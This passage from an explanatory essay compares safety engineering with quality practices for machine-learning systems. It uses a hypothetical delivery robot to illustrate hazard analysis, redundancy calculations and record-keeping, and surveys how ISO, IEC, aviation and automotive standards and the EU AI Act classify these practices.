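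The last step is to explain what could cause each unsafe command. The planner might fail to command a stop because the detector missed a man in the dark, because the camera image arrived late, or because an engineer calculated the stopping distance for dry pavement. The team also examines how a correct command could fail to take effect, for instance because the brakes are wet. The team considers the detector's accuracy only in this step, as one possible cause among several. To reduce the risk of missing a man in the dark, the team could forbid deliveries after sunset instead of demanding a better detector.

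### FMEA and learned models

FMEA works in the opposite direction. Engineers list the parts of a system and the ways each can fail, then work out what would follow. In the row for the robot's brakes, they might write that worn pads lengthen the stopping distance. In another row, they might write that the planner stops the robot if the camera goes dead. They may add how often each failure happens, which for brake pads they can measure by running many until they wear out.

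Leveson considers FMEA unsuitable for safety analysis because hazards can also arise from parts that work correctly. The white paper describes an accident at an English chemical plant where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. Its programmers had instructions that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave everything as it was. The computer did this when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. It had just added the catalyst and had barely begun to increase the cooling water, so the reactor overheated and its relief valve released the contents into the air.

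An FMEA of the plant might well have included a row for low oil in the gearbox, but the listed effect, an alarm while the controls held steady, would have looked harmless. Someone who started from the hazard of an overheating reactor would have had a reason to ask when the water might be too low. Leveson's remedy is to have the computer open the water valve before the catalyst valve, which takes less work than estimating how often the two events will coincide.

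Khlaaf also objects that FMEA comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure an average time between failures. Software failures are systematic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure and only a design change removes it. Engineers have even less information about how a learned model will fail, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

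Suppose the robot's detector misses one person in 1,000 in a test. Its misses depend on what is in the image, so they may nearly all be people in dark coats at dusk. Duplicating the part, the usual remedy for random failures, doesn't work here. A second set of brakes helps when the first wears out, but a second copy of the detector will miss the same person if it is given the same image.

Some sources do accept FMEA for learned models. *Safety* recommends asking, for every model, how a prediction could be wrong and what hazard might follow, then working backwards from each hazard to look for other causes. Khlaaf accepts FMEA for defects in components, as long as it is part of a wider analysis of the system. The two positions are compatible if engineers list the failure modes but leave out the failure rates. For example, if a row states that the detector may place a person a metre too far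 away, engineers can ask what the robot would then do without knowing how often the error happens.

### A better detector or a second stop

A hypothetical example shows why safety engineers often look beyond the component that made the mistake. Suppose a company's robots meet people on their path 1,000 times a day, the detector misses one person in 1,000, and every miss leads to a dangerous approach. In a dangerous approach, the robot gets too close to a person to stop in time. The company then has one dangerous approach a day.

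If the developers halve the misses, which could take months of collecting and labelling images, dangerous approaches fall to 0.5 a day. Alternatively, the engineers could fit a short-range ultrasonic sensor wired directly to the brakes, so that it works without the camera, the detector or the planner. If the sensor catches 99 per cent of the people the detector misses, 0.01 dangerous approaches a day remain.

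That calculation assumes that the sensor does equally well wherever the detector does badly. A heavy dark coat may be hard to see and may also absorb the sensor's sound pulses. Suppose that 5 per cent of the detector's misses happen in conditions where the sensor is blind too, and that it catches 99 per cent of the rest. The daily figure becomes:

(0.05 × 1) + (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0595

| Change to the robot | Dangerous approaches a day | About one every |
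|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | day |
| Detector misses half as many people | 0.5 | 2 days |
| Separate stop catches 99% of misses | 0.01 | 100 days |
| The same stop, but blind to 5% of misses | 0.0595 | 17 days |
| Complete records and no design change | 1 | day |

The shared blind spot makes dangerous approaches almost six times as frequent as the simple calculation predicts. Improving the sensor outside that blind spot would hardly help, since even perfect performance on the other 95 per cent would leave 0.05 dangerous approaches a day. The engineers would do better to find out which conditions cause both devices to fail and slow the robot down in those conditions.

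Adding a second device may not always be better than improving the model. A detector that missed only one person in 100,000 would also bring the rate down to 0.01, and an ultrasonic sensor that brakes for every hedge would soon annoy customers. But a hundredfold improvement in a detector is hard to achieve, and a team that thinks only about accuracy may never consider the sensor.

The rate stays at one a day even with complete records, because keeping records doesn't change the robot on the street. The records might help an engineer discover that heavy coats are a problem, but the rate would fall only once somebody acted on that discovery.

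### A hazard with no error in it

All of those figures count misses, but the robot can also endanger someone when the detector misses nobody. Suppose it rolls onto a kerb ramp, the short slope between the pavement and the road, while people are waiting to cross in front of it. The detector marks them, the planner commands a stop, and the brakes hold. The people then walk off, and a woman in a wheelchair arrives from the other side of the road. She needs the ramp to get out of the traffic, but the robot stays on it because she is a person within three metres on the path ahead. A more accurate detector would not prevent this, because it would detect her more reliably and so keep the robot on the ramp.

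An FMEA has no row for this, because nothing has failed. It belongs in the second row of the STPA table, as a stop command that the planner gives while the robot is on a kerb ramp. This entry matches neither H-1 nor H-2. The handbook treats such a mismatch as a sign that the list may be missing a hazard, so the team would add H-3, in which the robot blocks someone's way out of the road. A suitable requirement would be that the robot must not enter a ramp until it can clear the ramp. But STPA would have helped only if someone doing the analysis had known who uses kerb ramps and mentioned those people.

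Something close to this happened in Pittsburgh in October 2019, when Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane street and found a delivery robot sitting motionless on the ramp at the far side. She wrote in CityLab (2019) that she was still in the road when the traffic light turned green. The University of Pittsburgh suspended its trial of the robots less than two hours after she complained online, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019).

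The robot's maker, Starship Technologies, attributed the real case to a mapping error at that junction and said that its robots were meant to wait behind the ramp. Ackerman doubted that there was any suitable place for a robot to wait. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* cites a report that the university resumed the tests after Starship had adjusted its software. Delivery robots were still causing obstructions in September 2026, when ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* showed several blocking a pavement in the city.

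The *STPA Handbook* gives a purer but less dangerous example. A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines. When the ferries moved, the devices all worked as designed and disabled the cars, and the ferries came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

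### How far the distinction holds

Accuracy still matters to safety. If misses cause most of the dangerous approaches and nothing else on the robot catches them, a better detector makes the robot safer. *Safety* states that fewer mistakes can mean fewer accidents, and Leveson acknowledges in her white paper that reliability and safety overlap.

The strongest evidence for reliability as an approach to safety comes from commercial aviation, which the white paper says relies heavily on it. Manufacturers identify hazards, trace them to components, and set a maximum failure rate for each component. They also design aircraft to survive failures and learn from past crashes. Leveson attributes the success of this approach partly to the fact that airliners change slowly, and reports that accident rates rose on aircraft with new technology such as computerised cockpits. A detector that receives new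 weights every month changes much faster. Even in aviation, manufacturers derive reliability targets from hazards. The robot's developers could do the same by working out how often the detector can be allowed to miss someone, given everything else that might stop the robot.

Some people object to the distinction because they count safety as a quality. *Safety* calls it "a relevant quality for most software systems", and ISO/IEC's current quality model for software products includes it. The *STPA Handbook* groups safety with security, maintainability and operability, as properties that emerge when parts interact. This is compatible with Leveson's argument, which is against using reliability as a substitute for safety. But developers who call safety a quality still have to work out its requirements. A customer whose groceries are late will complain, and the company will learn what to improve,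 but it may not hear from the woman in the wheelchair, who ordered nothing, until the robot has trapped her in the road.

The distinction between preventing hazards and improving quality is clear only if harm means only injury and damage, and Leveson's own definitions are broader. *Engineering a Safer World* extends safety to failed missions and to losses of equipment, money and information, and the STPA handbook lists loss of customer satisfaction as something a team might want to prevent. By that standard, late groceries are a loss and a slow robot may be a hazard. STPA can then be used for almost any goal, and the handbook says that companies are beginning to use it for quality.

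Researchers in resilience engineering, who study how people cope when complex work departs from the plan, argue that no design anticipates everything and that systems stay safe partly because people adapt. Erik Hollnagel, a prominent member of this school, contrasts "Safety-I", which tries to prevent things from going wrong, with "Safety-II", which studies how work usually goes right. Hollnagel takes Safety-I to be current engineering practice. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replies that Safety-I has very little in common with anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. That may be a fair defence of the profession, but it doesn't settle how much designers can foresee.

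*Engineering a Safer World* describes a case that supports both sides. In June 1972, a cargo door opened on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and severed the control cables that ran through it. The pilot, Bryce McCormick, had worried about this failure and had taught himself to steer the aircraft with its engines alone, and he landed it safely. The manufacturer blamed a baggage handler and left the basic design unchanged. In March 1974, the same failure occurred on a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. The American aviation regulator did not order changes that removed the hazard until after this second accident.

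Resilience researchers point out that McCormick's skill saved an aircraft that its designers had left vulnerable. Leveson argues that the next crew should not have needed the same skill. Ackerman also had to improvise, forcing her wheelchair up the kerb beside the ramp. This move jolts her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway, with the traffic behind her.

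## Arguments over which discipline the records belong to

Preventing hazards and improving quality are different aims, but one record can serve both. A list of the images used to build the robot's detector helps an engineer rebuild it, and may also help a safety assessor notice that none of them show the pavement at dusk. Researchers disagree about which discipline such a record belongs to, and some would rather stop separating the two.

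### Records as software engineering

A supermarket that trains a model to predict how many lettuces to order will want to know which sales figures went into it, so that if the forecasts go wrong, someone can find the bad figures, correct them and retrain the model. The supermarket has no hazard analysis and needs none, because a bad forecast wastes some lettuce at worst, but its lineage records look much like the robot's.

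Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, argue that building a dataset is a form of engineering. A dataset is infrastructure, in their view, because other systems depend on it and people take it for granted until it breaks. They therefore adapt five documents from software development:

| Document | What it records |
|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Who needs the data, and for what |
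| Design document | How the team will meet those requirements, and which trade-offs it made |
| Implementation diary | Why people collected and labelled the data as they did |
| Testing report | Whether the finished dataset meets its requirements |
| Maintenance plan | How the team will notice and fix errors and stale data |

Each document has a named owner because it is otherwise hard to say who should answer for a mistake when many people work on a dataset. Hutchinson and colleagues describe accountability as a process in which someone supplies information (here, through the documents), others discuss it, and consequences follow.

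The supermarket could use all five documents. But Hutchinson and colleagues also care about harm, and one of their examples is police data that reflected corrupt and discriminatory policing. They call good dataset practices a prerequisite for mitigating harmful impacts, and their testing report covers whether the dataset is safe to use.

A more serious objection is that the supermarket example shows only that people would keep records if nothing could cause harm, not what the records are for when something can. Hospitals would wash their sheets even if nobody could catch an infection from them, but hospital laundry is still part of infection control because the risk of infection affects how hot the wash has to be. Similarly, the robot's hazards may be why its developers record how dark it was when each picture was taken, which developers of a machine that sorts potatoes under a lamp would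 not need to do.

### Records as part of safety engineering

Mohseni and colleagues compare machine learning with what engineers expect of safety-critical software, and identify five open challenges, two of which concern records. They call documenting and reviewing the specification a crucial step in engineering safety, and say that engineering safety also requires "implementation transparency", the ability to trace an implementation back to its design requirements. On this view, a developer who cannot trace a detector this way has left a safety task undone, even if the detector performs well.

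MIRI's 2013 essay *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* offers a reason for such a requirement. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The essay summarises what it calls a common view, that testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, but being able to inspect its workings gives people more ways to verify it. This matters most where a wrong decision could kill someone and could not be reversed. People can usually inspect a program made of logical rules more easily than a neural network, so the essay suggests investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque ones clearer.

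MIRI uses "transparency" to mean something closer to interpretability, so its argument is mainly about which kind of model to choose, not which records to keep. The essay also qualifies the common view: a system with 200 rules may be easy to inspect, but it is less clear that one with 100,000 would be. It quotes the AI researcher John Fox's warning that even formal proofs are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate hazards.

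The main weakness of this position is that safety engineers need many things that are not part of safety engineering. An engineer may need to know the robot's weight to calculate its stopping distance, but that doesn't make weighing the robot part of safety engineering. Mohseni and colleagues themselves define safety as a property of the whole system and limit their survey to the dependability of its learned components.

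Khlaaf suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. Developers of safety-critical software often work to a safety integrity level, a target for how reliably a safety function must work when needed, and higher levels require more rigorous development. Khlaaf argues that for learned models this rigour must extend to data lineage, but that it is meant to reduce risk, not to identify it. On this account, the robot's lineage records can contribute to safety once a hazard analysis has established how much depends on the detector. Without that analysis, keeping the records is still good engineering, but nobody knows how much they matter to safety.

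### Three layers

In *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, McDermid and Jia (2020) divide the work between the disciplines. They call their model an "AI sandwich" because it places machine learning between two layers of established safety practice.

| Layer | What people do there |
|---|---|
| System safety | Find hazards, derive safety requirements and assemble the evidence |
| Machine learning safety | Collect data, then train and test the model against those requirements |
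| Safety-critical software engineering | Apply coding standards and search the code for errors |

Safety requirements pass down from the top layer, and evidence passes up to it. The evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

McDermid and Jia's example is a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The program's treatment policy was derived using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward. A sudden large change in the vasopressor dose can disturb a patient's blood pressure or heart rhythm, so McDermid and Jia classed such changes as a hazard. Under the learned policy, 35 per cent of patients would have had such a change, compared with 2.6 per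 cent under the treatment clinicians actually gave.

The program had considered only the patient's current state, which did not include the change from the previous dose, so it could not learn to avoid sudden changes in dose. McDermid and Jia added that information and penalised large changes during training. The share of patients with a sudden change fell to 7.87 per cent, a large improvement but still three times the clinicians' rate. McDermid and Jia took the hazard from clinical knowledge without carrying out a full hazard analysis, so the example shows how a known hazard can shape training but doesn't test whether the top layer would find the right hazards.

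The people who train the program can keep a development log, which serves as evidence in the safety case that they carried out each stage properly. The report from the code-checking tool provides similar evidence for the bottom layer of this model. An assessor would want the report to list no errors, but could overlook style warnings. The log is thus an engineering record when a developer writes it, and becomes safety evidence when someone uses it to support a claim about a hazard.

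*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) develops the approach further, with one safety case for the learned component and another for the whole system. It places transparency in a separate process concerned with social acceptability, alongside principles such as fairness and human autonomy. Under this division, a test report that the robot's maker gives to a safety assessor would belong to the safety case, while a published model card might belong mainly to social acceptability.

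Layering is harder to apply to general-purpose models because the top layer must start from a known use. The robot delivers groceries on particular streets, but a language model may be used both to draft contracts and to answer medical questions. Khlaaf considers the risks of such models intractable to assess as a whole and recommends assessing each intended use separately. Aviation regulators likewise approve particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general.

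This solution often divides the layers between companies. The language model's developer has the training records, while the hospital or law firm that buys access knows how its staff will use the model. If the developer shares only a summary, the buyer may have to write the top layer of the argument without the evidence from the middle layer.

### One set of tools

The National Academies committee goes beyond cooperation between layers, finding that putting learned components safely into physical systems requires a new engineering discipline that draws on machine learning and systems engineering. *Safety Factories* (Cârlan, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025), a short manifesto, proposes the more immediate step of merging the tools.

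Many software companies run a software factory, which automatically rebuilds and tests the product whenever a programmer changes something. A failed test can block the change. A shared repository shows who altered each line and who reviewed it. Cârlan and colleagues contrast this with safety engineering, where people often use separate programs that store overlapping information in different formats. Safety experts keep these files consistent by hand, and some documents exist only to satisfy a process or a law.

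In a safety factory, engineers would write the safety case in a machine-readable form and store it in the same repository as the code. A safety build would run alongside each software build. Suppose a developer raises the robot's top speed from five to six kilometres an hour. With the same brakes, its braking distance grows by 44 per cent. Under the usual arrangement, the safety team might not find out until next month's meeting. In a safety factory, a link would connect the speed setting to the claim that the robot can stop within three metres, and the build would report a problem until someone supplied new evidence or restored the old speed.

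Developers could tolerate some gaps for a while, as long as the system kept them visible. Assessors would search the live repository instead of reading a PDF. It would also matter less which department owned the lineage record, because everyone would work from the same copy.

The factory could check only claims that someone had written down. A build with no claim about kerb ramps would pass even if the robot blocked a wheelchair user's way out of the road. Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify safety only for the whole system, including its hardware, and that railways and aerospace require an independent assessment of every software release. They report no trial of their proposal. Wagner's employer, Edge Case, is developing a similar product.

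Automation may also discourage the thinking that makes a record useful. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets for this reason, whereas the manifesto calls for automatic documentation. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) similarly warns that an engineer who starts from an AI-generated hazard analysis may adopt its framing and miss whatever it left out. The paper proposes four ways such drafts can weaken human reasoning, and argues that their effects multiply. For example, if each left an engineer with 90 per cent of her ability to spot hazards, all four together would leave her with about 66 per cent.

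The paper also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The experiment did not study safety engineers, and the manifesto proposes automating checks and paperwork, not having an AI write the hazard analysis. The result is therefore more a warning about how companies might extend the proposal than a reason to reject it. But even if the safety factory succeeded, the two disciplines would remain separate.

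### What "AI safety" covers

The phrase "AI safety" further confuses the question because it names a research field with a different history from safety engineering. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studied whether advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare several definitions of the field. Under the Engineering Conception, work belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies safety engineering methods, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks. Under the Safety Conception, which they prefer, a research project belongs if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever its methods.

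The Engineering Conception would readily include a hazard log. It would include a model card if its authors had used a hazard analysis to decide what to test and report, but probably not a lineage record that existed only to help people rebuild a model. The Safety Conception classifies work by its aim, so research on model cards would count if it aimed to stop hospitals from using unsuitable models, but not if it aimed to help developers attract customers.

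Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that transparency may be valuable even when it does not reduce harm. Someone denied a bank loan, for example, may be entitled to know why. They also regard accountability as mainly a matter of justice for people harmed by AI systems. On their view, some documentation would therefore fall outside AI safety, though they allow that work can belong to several disciplines at once.

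They object that the Engineering Conception excludes useful work, such as theoretical research on whether AI agents would have reasons to harm people, and proposals to license powerful models. They argue that a field would prevent more harm by choosing projects for their expected benefit than by ruling some out because of their methods. This is persuasive as long as people can estimate the benefit. But safety engineers developed formal methods partly because well-meaning designers kept overlooking hazards, and well-meant records can also fail to protect people.

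It is also unclear what counts as an engineering method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a "classic safety engineering framework" in which developers specify the desired behaviour, design a system to match, and verify the result. Engineers could follow those steps to build a reliable coffee machine without considering whether it might scald someone. The document covers risk assessment as a separate area of research. If the three steps alone defined safety engineering, almost any traceability record could count as safety work.

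### Three tests of belonging

People disagree partly because some classify a practice by its origin, others by its purpose, and others by what determines its content. These criteria lead to the same discipline for some records but not for others.

| Record | Where the practice came from | What it is for | What decides its content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Electronics, medicine and warning labels | Helping people choose and use a model | The intended use and the factors likely to affect performance |
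| Data lineage record | Database research | Rebuilding models and tracing faults | What went into training |
| Hazard log | Military system safety | Making sure that someone deals with each hazard | The hazard analysis |
| Incident log for an online service | Healthcare and avionics, for its no-blame approach | Preventing repeat failures | The company's criteria for a reportable incident |

The hazard log belongs to safety engineering by all three tests. Khlaaf's sample entry describes a language model producing biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. The entry lists the severity as critical and the likelihood as "occasional", between one in 1,000 and one in ten. The figures are illustrative, but the entry's only purpose is to describe a hazard and its risk.

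A lineage record usually belongs to software or data engineering by all three tests. Gebru and colleagues mention that database researchers had studied provenance extensively, while people in machine learning rarely discussed it. But hazards can still change what goes into the record. The National Academies committee observes that machine learning researchers usually assume someone has already collected the data, whereas safety engineers have to specify what data they need. If the robot's safety engineer asks for pictures taken after sunset, the time on each picture becomes evidence that the team met her requirement.

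Model cards are harder to assign to a discipline. Mitchell and colleagues drew on datasheets for electronic components and a reporting standard for medicine, and based the section about unsuitable uses on warning labels for food and toys. A buyer can use a card to avoid harm from choosing the wrong model, or just to find a more accurate one. Mitchell and colleagues intend developers to release a card only after a careful review finds that the model's foreseeable benefits outweigh its foreseeable risks, so the main safety decision comes before the card and relies on other work.

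The tests conflict most for the incident log, because its origin suggests that it belongs to safety engineering while its purpose suggests reliability. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's book on running reliable online services, explains how engineers write a "postmortem" after a failure. They look for contributing causes without blaming anyone, because people who fear punishment hide problems. The chapter traces this approach to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill, but Google uses it for failures such as a website going down.

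The content of an incident log depends on which events qualify. Google advises teams to set the criteria in advance, and lets anyone with a stake in an event request a postmortem. If the robot's maker logged only software crashes and late orders, the robot stuck on the kerb ramp might appear as a late order, with no mention of the woman waiting in the road. If the criteria came from a list of hazards that included blocking someone's way out of the road, the log would record the danger to her.

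Origin is the least useful test, since an outage at a music service is not a safety problem even if the company handles it with a practice borrowed from aviation. Purpose is more informative, but a company can keep one record for several purposes, or change the purpose without changing the record. The content test is easier to apply because a reviewer can ask why any given item is in the file, but the answer may be ambiguous. For example, an engineer might record the light level in each picture to help find bugs, or because a hazard analysis required it. The reviewer could tell these cases apart only if someone had linked the light level to a hazard.

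## Where technical standards and European law place these practices

Standards committees and lawmakers have to classify each of these practices so that developers know which rules to follow and assessors know what to check. Their choices are evidence of how institutions divide the work between quality and safety, but the evidence is imperfect, since a committee may have put a practice under one heading only because the other didn't exist yet.

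### Safety as a software quality

ISO and IEC publish a family of software quality standards called SQuaRE. One of them, ISO/IEC 25010, lists characteristics for specifying and judging a product, such as reliability and maintainability. In the second edition, ISO/IEC (2023) added safety, bringing the list to nine characteristics, and divided safety into five parts.

| Part of safety | Example on the delivery robot |
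|---|---|
| Operational constraint | The robot keeps to a safe speed on a slope |
| Risk identification | It recognises that the pavement is icy |
| Fail safe | Its brakes close if the battery dies |
| Hazard warning | It alerts the operator early enough for her to take over |
| Safe integration | It stays safe when engineers fit a new camera |

All five are abilities of the finished product. "Risk identification" here means that the robot must notice danger while it is running, which is different from hazard analysis. Developers can use the list to check whether the robot's requirements omit a whole topic, such as warnings. The list doesn't specify which speed is dangerous on which slope, so they still need a hazard analysis to supply those details.

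ISO/IEC 25059 adapts the same model to AI systems. ISO/IEC (2023) published it in June, five months before the revised 25010, so it builds on the 2011 edition, which had no safety characteristic. The committee had to fit several new qualities under existing headings, and put transparency under usability, robustness under reliability, and intervenability under security. *Extensions of ISO/IEC 25000 Quality Models to the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (Natale, 2022) describes the same arrangement in the draft and mentions that the committee was defining safety in other standards.

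Classifying transparency under usability is reasonable if transparency is mainly meant to help people choose a system that suits them, which is the first benefit the standard lists. But the standard also counts training data, test data and logs as transparency information, and it describes uses for such information that a safety engineer would recognise. It notes that the information makes malfunctions easier to investigate, and that missing processing records can make risks harder to treat.

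Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene "in a timely manner to prevent harm or hazard". The standard describes the key to it as moving the system from an unsafe state to a safe one. For the robot, this would be the operator's remote stop, which has little to do with protecting the system from attackers. The committee probably put intervenability under security because the model had no safety heading. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024) treats the missing heading as a notable gap, and adds safety to the model before matching the Act's requirements to quality attributes.

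The second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 will have a safety heading. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, the European copy of the draft, includes safety and its five parts but still lists intervenability under security. That placement alone does not show that an emergency stop is a security feature.

The draft also classifies traceability as a quality of AI services and defines it as the degree to which outcomes "can be traced to or from the user needs". Under that definition, the robot's maker could have excellent traceability without linking anything to a hazard. The woman in the wheelchair who needed the kerb ramp was not a user, so her needs would be traced only if somebody had added them for another reason.

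Both editions have an annex titled "How a risk-based approach relates to a quality-based approach and quality models". In Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 25059* (2024), the Australian edition of the 2023 text, this is Annex B, which covers the relationship with other international standards and then compares the approaches. The annex is informative, so compliance doesn't require following it. Its inclusion suggests that the committee saw risk and quality as two approaches whose relationship needed explaining, even though it put qualities concerned with harm into a quality model.

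National standards bodies voted on the draft of the new edition of ISO/IEC 25059 between 18 December 2025 and 12 March 2026. ISO lists it as under development, with voting closed, but the software architecture site arc42 already describes it as a final draft on its page *ISO/IEC 25059*. CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date. The 2023 edition remains the published standard.

### How severity sets the amount of tracing

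Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a robot's planner commanding a stop. Its standards set how much tracing and documentation a developer must provide according to how badly someone could get hurt, but they don't place those records under a heading.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. A safety function that works continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours on average at level 1, and less than once in 100 million hours at level 4. Developers can't demonstrate the stricter figure by testing, since 100 million hours is more than 11,000 years. The standard therefore also recommends development techniques for each level. In the 2010 edition, tracing system safety requirements to software safety requirements is "recommended" at levels 1 and 2 and "highly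 recommended" at levels 3 and 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique should explain why and get the assessor to agree.

The levels in DO-178C, the aviation standard, work in a similar way.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How far the developer must trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | From system requirements to source code, with a check on compiled code that doesn't match the source |
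| B | Hazardous | 69 | From system requirements to source code |
| C | Major | 62 | From system requirements to source code |
| D | Minor | 26 | From system requirements to high-level software requirements |
| E | None | 0 | No tracing required |

The number of objectives drops most between levels C and D, although the code may be equally complicated at both. A program that controls a reading lamp could have the same number of lines and the same programmer as one that controls the flaps, but only the flaps program needs a trace for every line.

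DO-178C also warns against treating these levels as measurements. A level describes how carefully people worked, and developing software to Level A doesn't give it a failure rate that a safety analyst could use in a calculation, as she could with a pump's. Most engineers would expect careful work to prevent accidents, but the table doesn't show how many accidents each extra objective prevents.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, explicitly separates quality from safety. Engineers rate each dangerous event for severity, for exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could do harm), and for controllability, where a higher number means that people are less able to avoid the harm. A table in the standard converts the ratings into a class, with the same result as adding them up: 10 is class D, the strictest, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower is "QM", for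 quality management, which means that ISO 26262 requires nothing beyond ordinary quality processes.

The standard doesn't cover pavement robots, but its method works for them. For example, a team could consider a robot bumping into a pedestrian at each of two sites.

| Site | Severity (1–3) | Exposure (1–4) | Controllability (1–3) | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business park | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | QM |
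| Outside a nursing home | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | C |

Under ISO 26262, whether a record falls under quality management or safety depends on the hazard, not on the type of record. Both sites use the same robot, detector and training images. At the business park, a record of those images is part of ordinary quality management. Outside the nursing home, the same record would have to meet a safety standard, and an independent assessor might ask to see it.

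Grading by severity requires too little paperwork if the team underestimates the hazard. A hazard that nobody has listed, such as the blocked kerb ramp, gets no class, not even QM.

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, relies less on a fixed scale. It requires a safety case and classifies the topics the case should address as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Developers have more freedom to choose their methods, but they also have to explain those choices more fully.

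### Extensions for learned components

These standards assume that engineers can specify a program before writing it. Committees have responded to machine learning by adding documents, but have not rewritten the scales.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, sorts uses of AI by how close they are to a safety function. At one end is a model that makes decisions inside the safety function, as the robot's detector does if the robot has no other way to detect people. At the other is a model that can't affect safety because the designers have separated it from everything safety-related, such as one that predicts which customers will want more milk. In between are models that help engineers develop a safety system, and models that only make dangerous situations more or less frequent.

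The report then divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I using existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can still identify the properties the model needs and find other methods of achieving them. For Class III, they can do neither. A pedestrian detector would probably be in Class II, though this depends on how strong the team's evidence is. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains advice but no requirements. ISO and IEC have also been working on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification that contains requirements.

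ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 for road vehicles, treats a training dataset much as a safety standard treats a component. The team derives requirements for the data from the vehicle's safety requirements, checks that the data meets them, analyses what could be missing, and maintains the dataset after release. The company whose robot hit a man at dusk had based its data requirement on delivery hours. Under the method in ISO/PAS 8800, it would have started with the people the robot must not hit and identified the lighting conditions in which the robot might encounter them.

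ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The latter covers hazards that arise when no part has broken, such as when fog blocks the view of a working sensor. This matters for learned components because a detector that misses a person usually hasn't malfunctioned in any ordinary sense. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and must review after a few years.

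In aviation, the European body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE have been writing a joint document, ED-324/ARP6983, which was still a draft in 2025. The draft separates training a model from installing it on an aircraft. The people who train the model derive requirements for it and its data from the aircraft system's requirements, then produce a complete description of the trained model. Software engineers implement that description and can trace their code to it, as DO-178C calls for.

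This restores the lower half of the broken chain described earlier, between the model and the code that runs it. The upper half, from the requirement to the weights, is still missing, and the draft uses records about data and tests in its place. The draft's approach is a more general version of the proposal by Dmitriev and colleagues to treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements.

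### Separate duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans some uses, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, and requires certain other systems to be disclosed as AI. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives exam-scoring software and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. A provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, has seven main duties.

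| Duty | Article | What it would require for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Find foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, and reduce them |
| Data governance | 10 | Check that the images suit the streets where the robot will run, and look for gaps |
| Technical documentation | 11 | Keep a file from which an authority can judge compliance |
| Logging | 12 | Build the robot so that it records relevant events automatically |
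| Transparency | 13 | Tell the operator how to use the robot and where it does badly |
| Human oversight | 14 | Make sure that a person can monitor the robot and stop it |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | Reach a suitable level of each, and declare the accuracy |

The provider must meet all of these requirements. A company that documented its images perfectly but never looked for risks would meet much of Articles 10 and 11 but breach Article 9, while one that found every hazard but kept no records would breach Article 11. The Act therefore offers little support for treating good records as a form of risk management, or careful risk management as a substitute for records.

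The articles refer to each other, and most of the references concern risk. Article 9 ranks risk-reduction measures in the same order as ISO/IEC's guide on safety, with design changes first and information for the user last. The technical file must describe the risk management system. It must also describe the training data, where relevant in "datasheets", the term that Gebru and colleagues use. Logs must cover events that help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, so a log that recorded only late deliveries would not be enough.

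The law classifies systems as high-risk by a quite different method from ISO 26262. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) reports a common criticism that the legal classification depends mainly on whether a system's intended purpose appears on a predefined list, and much less on the probability and severity of harm in a given place. Moving a robot from a business park to a nursing home can change its class under the ISO method, but a list of purposes would treat the two sites alike. A list is easier to apply and harder for a company to dispute, which has some value because providers have an incentive to seek a lower classification, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out.

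### Dates, machinery and the first standard

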